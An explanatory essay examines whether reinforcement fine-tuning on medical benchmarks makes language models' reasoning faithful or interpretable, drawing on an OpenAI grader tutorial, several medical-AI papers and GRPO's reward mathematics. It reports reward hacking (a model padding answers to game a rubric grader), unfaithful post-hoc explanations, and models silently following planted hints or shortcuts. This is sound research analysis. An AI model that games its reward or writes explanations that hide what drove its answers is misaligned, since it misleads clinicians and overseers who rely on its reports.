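# Does reinforcement fine-tuning on a domain benchmark make a model's reasoning interpretable or faithful?

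## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts a language model to a specialist task. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In medicine the questions usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. Developers who train a model this way often report that its benchmark score goes up and that the reasoning it writes before its answer gets longer or reads better. Some then conclude that the model's decision process has become more interpretable and more clinically consistent, but these two results alone do not establish that.

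OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a tutorial for developers, describes fine-tuning o4-mini on 100 medical questions. The model gained about five points, and OpenAI took the shift in scores as a sign of "stronger medical reasoning". OpenAI also compared one sample of reasoning from before the training with one from after, and remarked that the later one "seems more careful".

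Research papers make the claim more boldly. In *Med3D-R1*, Lai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about three-dimensional chest scans, and they credit their method with "more trustworthy and interpretable diagnoses". The reinforcement stage raised accuracy on one four-option benchmark from 27 to 42 percent, where guessing would give 25. The only other support for the claim is ratings of the written reasoning by one radiologist and one language model. In their limitations section, they concede that their training signal risks "fluent yet weakly evidenced explanations".

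### The basic terms

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It answers a question by producing one token after another. Medical benchmarks for such models rely heavily on licensing examinations. *Critique of impure reason*, a review in the journal eLife, lists question sets from the United States, mainland China, Taiwan and India, and argues that accuracy on them reveals little about how a model reaches its answers. The review distinguishes a reasoning outcome, the conclusion reached, from reasoning behaviour, the flow of logic that led there.

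A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Some providers hide it. OpenAI states in its developer guide, *Reasoning models*, that it does not expose the raw reasoning and instead offers a shortened summary of it. The "more careful" reasoning in OpenAI's tutorial was such a summary. A doctor who reads one could be misled in two ways, because the summary may misreport the trace and the trace may misreport what produced the answer.

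Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. If the examples contain worked reasoning by physicians, the model learns to write text that resembles it. RFT needs no worked examples, only a grader, which may be a few lines of code that compare two strings or a language model. *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide to its service, describes a loop that samples several responses to each question, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to favour the better-scoring ones. OpenAI has since closed the service to new users, but researchers run the same kind of training on open models. When the score comes from checking the final answer against a known one, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for it, GRPO, compares each response's score with the average for all the responses sampled for the same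 question.

OpenAI also warns in the guide that a model can reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning if lucky guesses can earn reward. It advises developers to make tasks hard to guess, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

### Five properties that the claim runs together

An invented exam question shows how much the phrase "interpretable and clinically consistent" can cover. A 61-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure has sudden, severe chest pain. His blood pressure is 30 points lower in his left arm than in his right, and an X-ray shows a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs that holds the heart and the great vessels. The question ends with "The surgeon on call asks for the most likely diagnosis." A fine-tuned model correctly answers aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Its reasoning trace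 cites the unequal pressures and the X-ray, much as a textbook would.

Suppose the training questions mentioned a surgeon almost only when the answer was dissection, and a cardiologist almost only when it was a heart attack. Suppose also that the model learned to rely on that word. If we change "surgeon" to "cardiologist" and nothing about the patient, the model answers heart attack. It is using a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the benchmark's answer without the reasoning that the benchmark's designers wanted to test.

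Accuracy is the first property, and the original answer has it. A benchmark score measures accuracy and nothing else on the list.

Medical correctness is a separate matter. Reasoning is medically correct if its steps are true and support the diagnosis. The reasoning in the invented case meets both conditions, but a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that in other cases. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes an evaluation of 21 models on 29 standardised cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the earlier step of listing candidate diagnoses, where they tended to settle on one too soon. Scoring only the final answers would not have revealed this weakness.

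Stability means that the model gives the same answer when someone runs it again. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as the word "surgeon", can be perfectly stable because the word is there every time. In OpenAI's tutorial, the fine-tuned model's average score stayed between 0.71 and 0.72 over three runs on the same 100 test questions, while o3, another OpenAI model, ranged from 0.65 to 0.71. This is a rough measure of stability, because three runs are few and a steady average can hide answers that change on individual questions. The grader was also a language model, so some of the variation may come from the grading.

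Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader. The textbook account of the dissection would convince most doctors. A study of a psychiatric model suggests that plausibility can rise without accuracy. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), three clinicians rated pairs of rationales, one from a base model and one from its reinforcement-trained version, without knowing which was which. Ratings for clarity and concision rose by an average of 0.85 points on questions that the training had corrected and 0.91 on questions that both models got wrong. Ratings for clinical accuracy and completeness were more closely related to whether the answer was right, rising by 2.18 points on the corrected questions but still by 0.42 on those that both models got wrong.

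Faithfulness, the last of the five, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. The invented trace is unfaithful because it attributes the answer to two findings that did not influence it and omits the word that did. Justifying an answer that was reached for other reasons is called post-hoc rationalisation.

Of these terms, "clinical consistency" has no settled meaning. People use it to mean medical correctness, agreement with clinicians or guidelines, or stability across runs. The invented model meets all three definitions on this question, but it would still be dangerous on a ward. If the next patient with a dissection, a tear in the aorta, is under a cardiologist's care, the model will diagnose a heart attack. Clot-dissolving drugs help in some heart attacks but can kill a patient with a dissection.

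### Faithful and plausible explanations

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is central to this question and predates today's reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They observed that many researchers confused the two, and they thought this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

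Their methodological advice is stricter than common practice in medical AI. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, and if they understood the model well enough to check, they would not need the explanation. Comparison with correct answers or expert-written explanations also fails, because these show what the model should have done, whereas a faithful method should explain a wrong prediction just as well as a right one. In the invented case, a trace that read "the question mentions a surgeon, so dissection" would be faithful, even though any doctor would reject the reasoning.

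An explanation can help people do their jobs merely because its appearance correlates with the system's accuracy, so its usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a made-up system that highlights words in its input. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

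Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. Their reason is that any explanation loses information by simplifying, so a determined critic will always find some input where explanation and model diverge. A single counterexample such as the surgeon question does not show that every trace from the model is worthless, but it does mean that nobody can trust the next one without checking it.

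### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that for a reasoning trace to be a faithful explanation, it should identify all the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describe how they relate to one another. They also surveyed 1,000 papers for claims that rest on such traces.

Causal relevance applies to individual steps. A step is irrelevant if the model still gives the same answer when the step is replaced with its negation. In the invented case, one would edit the trace so that the two arms have equal pressures and see whether the model still concludes dissection.

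Causal dependence requires that the conclusion depend on the stated reasoning rather than on something unstated. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 centimetres. The model calculates the third side, 13, and adds the three to get a perimeter of 30. If the question also includes a false hint that the sides add up to 32, the model may go through the same steps, answer 32, and never mention the hint. Every step but the last is then correct, but the answer doesn't depend on those steps.

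The results of Lai and colleagues hint at how this might look in a medical model. Their trained model scored 41.9 percent with an instruction to reason first and 40.3 percent without it, up from about 27 percent in both cases before the reinforcement stage. Most of the improvement therefore appears with or without the instruction. These averages don't show whether the reasoning text affected the answer in particular cases, but they make it hard to argue that the new skill lies in that text.

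A trace is complete if it states every critical cause of the conclusion. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One set of features did something like a table lookup ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60") while others calculated. When the model was asked how it got the sum, its explanation gave the schoolbook method of carrying the one and left out the lookup. The trace about the chest-pain patient is incomplete in the same way, because it omits the word "surgeon".

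Soundness means following the proper standards of reasoning, whether those of logic, law or medicine. A trace that computes the triangle's third side as 16 and then adds it as 13 is unsound, even though the total is correct. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but shortly afterwards they call all four conditions jointly necessary. The first statement seems better, because a trace that accurately reports a model's bad argument is still faithful. Soundness is therefore closer to medical correctness than to faithfulness.

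Barez and colleagues add that a trace need not report every internal computation to be faithful. It can be an idealised causal model, which leaves out a great deal but still gets the important causes right. Much of the dispute over faithfulness is about how much a trace may leave out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, argues that critics have mistaken incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over many components, and any account in ordinary sentences has to compress it. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that failed to mention a planted hint, replaced each trace with an ellipsis, and found that the answer changed in up to 60 percent of cases, depending on the model and the hint. So some of those traces had influenced the answer despite the omission. Barez and colleagues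 accept that tests of this kind can overstate the problem, but hold that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still a serious risk. The verdict on the invented case is the same on either view, because the omitted word decided the answer.

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar training cases and then explains it from textbook knowledge. A doctor can check the textbook argument on its merits and may find it helpful. But the doctor learns nothing about when the copying will go wrong, and may trust the model too much. A trace can also be useful for its monitorability, which is how well an observer can use it to detect what influenced the model's behaviour. A monitor may need only one revealing sentence, not the correct account of the main causes that an explanation must give.

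Each of the five properties needs different evidence. Scores on unseen questions measure accuracy, repeated runs measure stability, and clinicians with a scoring guide can judge whether the reasoning is medically correct or whether it persuades them. None of these methods measures faithfulness, which Jiang and colleagues point out cannot be scored from the output alone. Even when a response is correct and complete, the model may have reached its answer by a process other than the written reasoning. Testing faithfulness requires an intervention. Researchers can add a cue to the question and check whether a model that follows the cue says so (a hint test), or remove one element of the question or the trace and see whether the answer changes (an ablation). They can also look inside the model, for instance with a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the internal activations.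 A probe alone shows only that the information is present, not that the model used it. Jiang and colleagues found just one clinical study that removed reasoning steps, and they caution that a changed answer does not by itself prove the original explanation faithful. Because the claim is that fine-tuning made the reasoning more interpretable, researchers also have to run the same test on the model before and after training.

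## How the claim is made in practice: one tutorial and a survey of papers

OpenAI's tutorial compares a model's scores and token counts before and after training, along with one pair of reasoning summaries, but none of these comparisons tests faithfulness. The tutorial is still worth examining because OpenAI published the code, the graders and most of the numbers, so anyone can check the evidence for each conclusion.

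### How OpenAI trained and scored the model

The cases came from a public set of open-ended medical questions. OpenAI kept the 9,169 that open with a patient's age, then drew 100 at random for training and another 100 for testing. It prompted o4-mini to answer with only a single phrase, such as the name of a disease or drug.

OpenAI tried three graders in turn. The first was a string comparison that gave 85 percent of the credit for overlapping text and 15 percent for an exact match. The reward stagnated when OpenAI trained against it. The measure was so crude that "gallstone ileus" lost almost a fifth of the credit because the reference answer was spelled "gall stone ileus".

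OpenAI then had GPT-4.1, another of its models, grade the answers with a rubric. The rubric added up points for a synonym, a disease in the same family, shared terms and an exact match. It deducted nothing for extra material, so the model learned to pad its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model's answer began "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin". Scores sometimes jumped by 20 to 30 percentage points with no gain in clinical accuracy. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its reward without getting better at the task its developers intended.

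OpenAI rewrote the rubric for the final grader. GPT-4.1 now sorted each answer into one of six levels of clinical similarity, which made up 90 percent of the score, and similarity of spelling made up the rest. "Valproic acid" in place of "valproate" scores 0.982, and "Crohn disease" in place of "ulcerative colitis" scores 0.308. OpenAI used this grader both to train o4-mini and to test it. The table gives the scores on the 100 test cases and each model's average number of reasoning tokens.

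| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average score | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 | 424 |
| o4-mini after fine-tuning | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 1,820 |
| o3 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 | 353 |

### Does the gain reflect stronger medical reasoning?

The grader received only the reference answer and the model's final phrase, not the patient's case or any of the reasoning. A higher score therefore means that GPT-4.1 rated the final phrases as closer to the reference phrases. The model could achieve this by reasoning better or by learning which wording or degree of specificity the grader scores highly, and the score can't separate these explanations. Testing with the training grader makes this worse, because any quirk of the rubric that the model learned to exploit also raises the test score.

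The gain is also small for a test of this size. Scores vary widely between cases, with a standard deviation of about 0.32, estimated from the tutorial's histogram. The standard error is then about 0.032 for each average over 100 cases, and about 0.045 for the difference between two independent averages. The 95 percent interval for the gain is therefore roughly −4 to +14 points. This interval is too wide, because both models answered the same cases and are likely to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison would account for that, but it needs each model's score on each case, which OpenAI did not print. If the correlation between the two sets of scores were 0.7, the interval would narrow to about 0 to 10 points. The three runs average out some of the randomness in the model's answers, but they add no new cases, and they all test the same trained model. So the improvement is probably real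 but could easily be half or twice the reported size.

OpenAI bases its remark about stronger reasoning on a histogram of the scores. According to the tutorial, fine-tuning moved answers from the 0.4 to 0.5 range into the 0.5 to 0.6 range, and because the grader puts clinical similarity above wording, this shift reflects better medical reasoning, "not just better phrasing". But in the counts printed beside the histogram, the number of answers between 0.4 and 0.5 rose from 7 to 9, while the number above 0.8 fell from 46 to 39 and the number in the lowest bin doubled from 4 to 8. If we place every answer at the midpoint of its bin, the base model averages about 0.60 and the fine-tuned one about 0.57, which reverses the reported order. Even with every answer at the top of its bin, the fine-tuned model would average only about 0.62, well below the 0.72 reported for the same run.

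One possible explanation is that the displayed outputs come from different runs of the notebook. At least some must, because the code that displays the reasoning summaries tries to read the sixth item in a list of three and would fail as printed. A more specific explanation is that the histogram shows scores from the old string grader. The tutorial lists five of the fine-tuned model's imperfect answers, and one has a score of 0.5037037037037037, although the final grader's instructions were to round to three decimals. The string grader's formula gives "carotid duplex ultrasound" a text overlap of 0.65 with "carotid doppler", and 85 percent of that is 0.5525, the printed score. The tutorial also reports 80 imperfect answers in that run, which leaves 20 exact matches, the same number as in the histogram's top bin.

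If this is right, OpenAI's chart measures overlap in phrasing, although OpenAI offered it as evidence of something beyond phrasing. The fine-tuned model did slightly worse on this measure, probably because its answers had grown longer again. One of the five reads "acute rheumatic fever due to group a streptococcal pharyngitis mediated by type ii hypersensitivity", while the reference is just "acute rheumatic fever". OpenAI noticed the verbosity and suggested that it often reflected more complete answers. The averages in the table do appear to come from the final grader, since each one comes out as a sum of 100 three-decimal scores. So this check doesn't undermine the five-point gain, but the histogram gives no reason to attribute the gain to reasoning.

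### Longer reasoning and one pair of summaries

The fine-tuned model used more than four times as many reasoning tokens as before. OpenAI took this to mean that it "spends more reasoning tokens to think through the question". Earlier in the same tutorial, OpenAI tells developers that token use often falls during training "as the model gets more confident". Either a rise or a fall can therefore be read as improvement, but neither is evidence of whether the reasoning text affects the answer. Token use also didn't consistently rise with score across models, since o3 used the fewest tokens but scored slightly above the untrained o4-mini.

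To show what the extra tokens contained, OpenAI displayed two reasoning summaries for one case about tumour staging. Doctors stage many cancers with the TNM system, in which T stands for the size and extent of the tumour, N for spread to nearby lymph nodes and M for spread to distant organs. OpenAI says the base model mentioned the tumour's size, skipped the staging rules and seemed unsure, while the fine-tuned model went through T and N step by step and explained why each applied. OpenAI based its remark about more careful reasoning on this contrast.

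One case out of 100 is anecdotal evidence, and OpenAI does not explain how it chose this one. In its comments on the pair, OpenAI does not say which model got the stage right. Some of the difference may also come from length, because these were summaries of hidden traces, and a summary of a trace four times as long will usually contain more steps. The comparison does suggest that the fine-tuned model's explanation of this case was more plausible. To learn whether the staging steps produced the answer, OpenAI would have had to change an input, such as the number of affected lymph nodes, and see whether the N step and the final stage changed together.

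The tutorial is about building graders, and much of it is cautionary. OpenAI reported the gamed grader when it could have shown only the one that worked. It acknowledged using o3 to check the grading where a real project would need medical experts, and called expert review "essential". It also noted that o3 and the fine-tuned model sometimes both scored zero on the same case, which suggests that some reference answers are wrong. The word "interpretable" does not appear in its conclusions, so a developer who cites the tutorial as evidence of interpretable reasoning is claiming more than OpenAI did.

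### How common the claim is

Barez and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers treat a reasoning trace as showing what happens inside the model. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract. From each paper they extracted the abstract, parts of the introduction and conclusion, and the sentences around words such as "interpretability" and "transparency". They used GPT-4o to assign each paper to one of five levels.

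Papers at the lowest level make no claim about interpretability, and those at the second use the word only as framing. Papers at the third level show the trace to people as an explanation, but nothing else in the paper depends on it. At the fourth level, the method depends on the trace being a true account of the model's computation, as when researchers diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning. At the fifth and highest level, an argument about safety or deployment depends on the trace being a true account. The prompt included a useful test for GPT-4o to draw the line: if someone proved that traces do not reflect the model's computation, which claims in the paper would become false?

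By this count, 21.7 percent of the papers made claims that would fail, 18.6 percent at the fourth level and 3.1 percent at the top. Another 15.2 percent presented traces as explanations but based nothing on them. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 (40 percent) made claims that would fail.

With only 35 medical papers, each one moves the share by almost three points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 56 percent. The whole interval is still above the overall figure, so sampling chance probably does not explain the whole gap. The labelling is a bigger worry. Barez and colleagues had a person classify 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level of each other 80 percent of the time. This standard is lenient because the headline figure depends on the boundary between two neighbouring levels, and a disagreement across that boundary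 counts as agreement.

The same check found 10 papers that GPT-4o had placed in the top two levels and the person had not. Most of them used traces in their method, for example as a reward signal, without claiming that this made anything interpretable. If GPT-4o places about 22 of every 100 papers at those levels and 10 of those are disputable, the true share could be nearer 12 percent, although the check did not measure how many papers GPT-4o wrongly left out of those levels. Barez and colleagues added manual checks for medicine and two other high-stakes fields to ensure "100% precision", but they do not say clearly whether these covered the level of the claim or only the subject of the paper. If the medical papers had the same rate of disputable labels as the rest, the 14 would fall to seven or eight.

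Barez and colleagues also examined the role of chain of thought in 276 papers that make interpretability a central goal. It was absent from 165, one component of the method in 81, and the means of interpretation in only 20. Treating a trace as an explanation therefore seems less common among interpretability researchers than the first survey alone might suggest.

The survey offers at most suggestive evidence about reinforcement fine-tuning, because it covers every use of chain of thought, including models that researchers only prompted, and does not report reinforcement fine-tuning separately. It also misses relevant papers that describe their traces in different terms, including MedVLM-R1, one of the best-known medical examples. We therefore have to read the papers themselves to see what evidence they give for calling a model "interpretable".

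### Visible reasoning as evidence

In *MedVLM-R1*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans. They call the result a step toward "trustworthy and interpretable AI in clinical practice". The reward was one point for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags, with nothing outside them, and up to one more point for the right letter. Average accuracy on MRI, CT and X-ray questions rose from 55 to 78 percent.

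The evidence for interpretability is that the reasoning exists and that four displayed examples look sensible. Pan and colleagues describe explicit reasoning as "a capability absent in all baselines", but they told only the trained model to think step by step inside the tags. They asked every baseline for just a letter. The untrained model might well have produced reasoning too if asked, so the comparison doesn't show that training created the ability.

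Their discussion is more careful than their abstract, which mentions none of the following problems. In one example, the model reached its answer by eliminating options rather than by medical analysis. In another, they question whether the model "merely retrofits an explanation after predicting the correct answer", which would be post-hoc rationalisation. They also report a trace that said only that the model would now analyse the image, followed by the correct letter. Such an answer earns the full reward under their rules. In other cases, the reasoning pointed to one option but the model picked another, which happened to be right.

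Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim in *Med-R1* about a second vision-language model, trained on eight kinds of medical image, which they say "generates interpretable reasoning explanations". The reward again checked for tags and the correct answer letter. But they also trained a version that had to answer without writing any reasoning, and it did better, with an average accuracy of 72.5 percent against 69.9. They suggest that the reasoning model relies on reasoning patterns learned in general-purpose training and produces rationales that don't fit medical images. If so, the explanations are a doubtful guide to how the model reads a scan, and the skill it gained from training does not depend on writing them.

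In one of the two examples they display, the model had to name the abnormality in an abdominal CT scan, choosing from pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract) and osteoporosis. In its trace, the model writes that the abnormality is "not immediately clear", then mentions a large dense mass that "could suggest a urolithiasis", and picks that. In the caption, they describe this as accurate detection. But the model could have guessed correctly by recognising only that the scan showed an abdomen, since pneumonia affects the lungs, sinusitis the sinuses and osteoporosis the bones.

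A later literature survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), repeats the claim without its qualifications. It lists "interpretable outputs enhancing transparency through explicit reasoning steps" among the advantages that Med-R1 "demonstrated". It also describes the rewards as rules derived from medical guidelines, but the rewards that Lai, Zhong and colleagues set out contain no medical content beyond the answer key.

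### Text overlap as evidence

Other researchers do report scores for interpretability. In *OncoReason*, Hemadri, Guruju and colleagues (2025) trained models on records from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center to predict whether cancer patients would survive and for how long. They base their claim of "state-of-the-art interpretability" on BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, three measures that compare a text with a reference text. BLEU counts the short word sequences that the two texts share. The version of ROUGE in the paper is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BERTScore uses another language model to compare the words by meaning. Researchers developed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summarisation, where a good output ought to resemble a good reference.

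DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, wrote the reference texts, which the abstract calls "expert-derived reasoning trajectories". Hemadri and colleagues gave it each patient's summary and actual outcome and had it write a justification, so the references explain an answer that DeepSeek-R1 already had. A model that scores well against them has learned to write like someone explaining a known result. Jacovi and Goldberg rejected expert-written explanations as a test of faithfulness, and these references are weaker still because they do not show how anyone predicted the outcome.

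Reinforcement learning also contributed very little to the scores. Supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's texts had already brought the better model to a BLEU score of 97.41 out of 100, and the reinforcement stage raised it to 98.15. A BLEU score of 98 would normally mean that the generated and reference texts are almost identical, yet the ROUGE score for the same outputs is 0.37 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Hemadri and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. They report that models with higher BLEU scores also predict survival more accurately, and treat this as a link between interpretability and accuracy. But the comparison covers only five models, and the top two are the two they had trained on both the reference texts and the outcomes.

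The reward during the reinforcement stage was for the correct outcome, a survival time in whole numbers and the right tags. It did not check the reasoning, though the paper credits the format rewards with keeping the reasoning "interpretable and structured". In one example from the appendix, the patient's record lists radiation therapy, but the trained model's trace gives the "absence of radiation" as a sign of a poor prognosis. A high average overlap with reference texts does not reveal an error like this, which a clinician with the record at hand would catch.

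Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation*, also describe their goal as transparency through "visible reasoning processes" and also reward the model for using the right tags. Their prompts described what each disease looks like, and they noticed that the model's reasoning often just repeated those descriptions. So they used the same BLEU measure for nearly the opposite purpose, measuring the overlap between the reasoning and the prompt, and tried both rewarding and penalising that overlap.

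With no reward or penalty for reciting textbook descriptions of diseases, the model averaged 60.9 percent accuracy over eight sets of medical images. Accuracy fell to 57.9 percent when training rewarded recitation and rose to 62.4 percent when training penalised it. Recitation would make a trace look well informed, but rewarding it made the answers worse. The result is tentative, because the penalty was ten times as strong as the reward and most of the gain came from a single set of blood-cell images. Yang and colleagues reported only accuracy, so we don't know how the penalty changed the reasoning.

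## What the training reward measures

MedVLM-R1, Med-R1 and OncoReason all learned from rewards based on the final answer and the format of the output. Whether such rewards can make reasoning more faithful depends on how the training algorithm uses them, which we can work out by hand for GRPO.

### From a score to an update

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Once the grader has scored a group of responses to the same question, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is the response's advantage:

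$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is the advantage of token $t$ in that response. The right-hand side doesn't contain $t$, so every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the reasoning or the answer.

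Training then adjusts the model's weights, $\theta$, to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{m_{i,t}-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{G\,n_i}\Big], \qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $m_{i,t}$ is what token $t$ of that response contributes before the penalty. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. Increasing $J$ therefore makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The clip, whose width is the small number $\varepsilon$, limits how much an update can gain by changing any one ratio. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, $\lambda$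 sets the size of the penalty for this, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over questions and sampled groups. No term in the formula refers to whether the reasoning is true or whether it produced the answer.

### Four responses to one question

Suppose the model writes four responses to the invented question about chest pain, two of them correct.

| Response | What happens in the reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
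|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weighs the unequal pressures and the X-ray against three diagnoses, then concludes | Aortic dissection | 1 | +1 |
| B | Names dissection in the first line because of the word "surgeon", then cites the same findings in support | Aortic dissection | 1 | +1 |
| C | Attributes the pain to a blocked coronary artery | Heart attack | 0 | −1 |
| D | Notes the unequal pressures but dismisses them as a measuring error | Heart attack | 0 | −1 |

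The average reward is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. (A program that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation would get ±0.87, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Response A reasons from the findings, while B guesses from the wording and adds a plausible explanation. Both get an advantage of +1. If they are equally long, training reinforces each token of B's made-up explanation with the same weight as each token of A's reasoning. If one is longer, each of its tokens gets less weight regardless of content, because the formula divides by length. Response D contains an observation that should have led to the right diagnosis, but training discourages those tokens as strongly as the tokens of the wrong conclusion.

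Giving an answer partial credit still doesn't measure the reasoning behind it. In a worked example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1 become advantages of about 0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.91. Training discourages the half-right response because its score is below the group's average, whatever its reasoning. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) and *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) both propose new rewards to address a known weakness of GRPO, which is that it rewards all correct answers equally, even when the quality of their reasoning differs.

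### What an answer reward selects for

Rewarding only answers can still improve reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem to this effect. They call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $p$ be the share of correct traces, $a$ the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, and $b$ the chance that an incorrect one does. The average reward is then $pa + (1-p)b$. Subtracting this from $a$ and from $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the expected advantage of each kind of trace in a large group:

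$$\text{correct: } \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{incorrect: } \frac{-p(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

If $a$ is greater than $b$, the expected advantage is positive for traces with correct reasoning and negative for the rest, so training makes correct reasoning more common. For example, suppose 40 percent of traces have correct reasoning, and these reach the right answer 90 percent of the time ($a = 0.9$), while the rest reach it 50 percent of the time ($b = 0.5$). The expected advantages are then about +0.51 for correct traces and −0.34 for the rest.

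Wen and colleagues also have evidence from competition mathematics. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By this standard, a model trained with answer rewards beat its base model on two recent competitions, whether each model had one attempt or 1,024. It did not beat the base model on a benchmark with many physics problems. They concede that $a$ may not exceed $b$ when a bias in the base model happens to produce right answers. Training could then reinforce bad reasoning.

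The theorem is about correctness, and response B's account could be correct without being faithful. But the algebra works for any property of a trace. Wen and colleagues substitute "long" for "correct" to explain why responses lengthen during training. If we substitute "faithful", $a$ is the chance that a faithful trace ends in the right answer on the training questions, and $b$ is the chance for an unfaithful one. Training makes faithful traces more common if they are right more often. If the two chances are equal, both expected advantages are zero, and the reward favours neither kind. If the benchmark has a reliable shortcut, such as the word "surgeon", unfaithful traces may be right more often, and training then makes faithful ones rarer.

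Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general version of this result, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

$T$ is the average level of some trait, $s$ is how strongly a response shows it, and $\omega$ is the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. The first term means that a trait spreads if the responses that show it become more likely, whether or not the trait caused their reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the suggestions in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

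The second term covers changes in how strongly the same response shows the trait. It is zero for traits we can judge from the text alone, since a rude reply is rude whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for faithfulness, because the same words may be a faithful account under one set of weights and an unfaithful one after more training, if the model has learned to get the answer in another way.

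Training also stops correcting the reasoning once the answers are reliably right. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every score equals the average and no response is reinforced over another. The training method in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. If a model always answers a question correctly, an answer reward can't improve its traces for that question, even if they are flawed. In a training run by Wen and colleagues, accuracy on many easier questions approached 100 percent while a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

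### What a format reward adds

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives equal weight to a reward for accuracy and a format reward for putting the reasoning between tags, and lists "enhancing interpretability" among the benefits of the format reward. But the format check only establishes that the text exists and where it begins and ends.

A format reward has some value because it works against the loss of reasoning traces, and without a trace there would be nothing to test for faithfulness. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that fine-tuning a reasoning model on ordinary questions and answers can make it stop producing reasoning traces while its final answers remain plausible.

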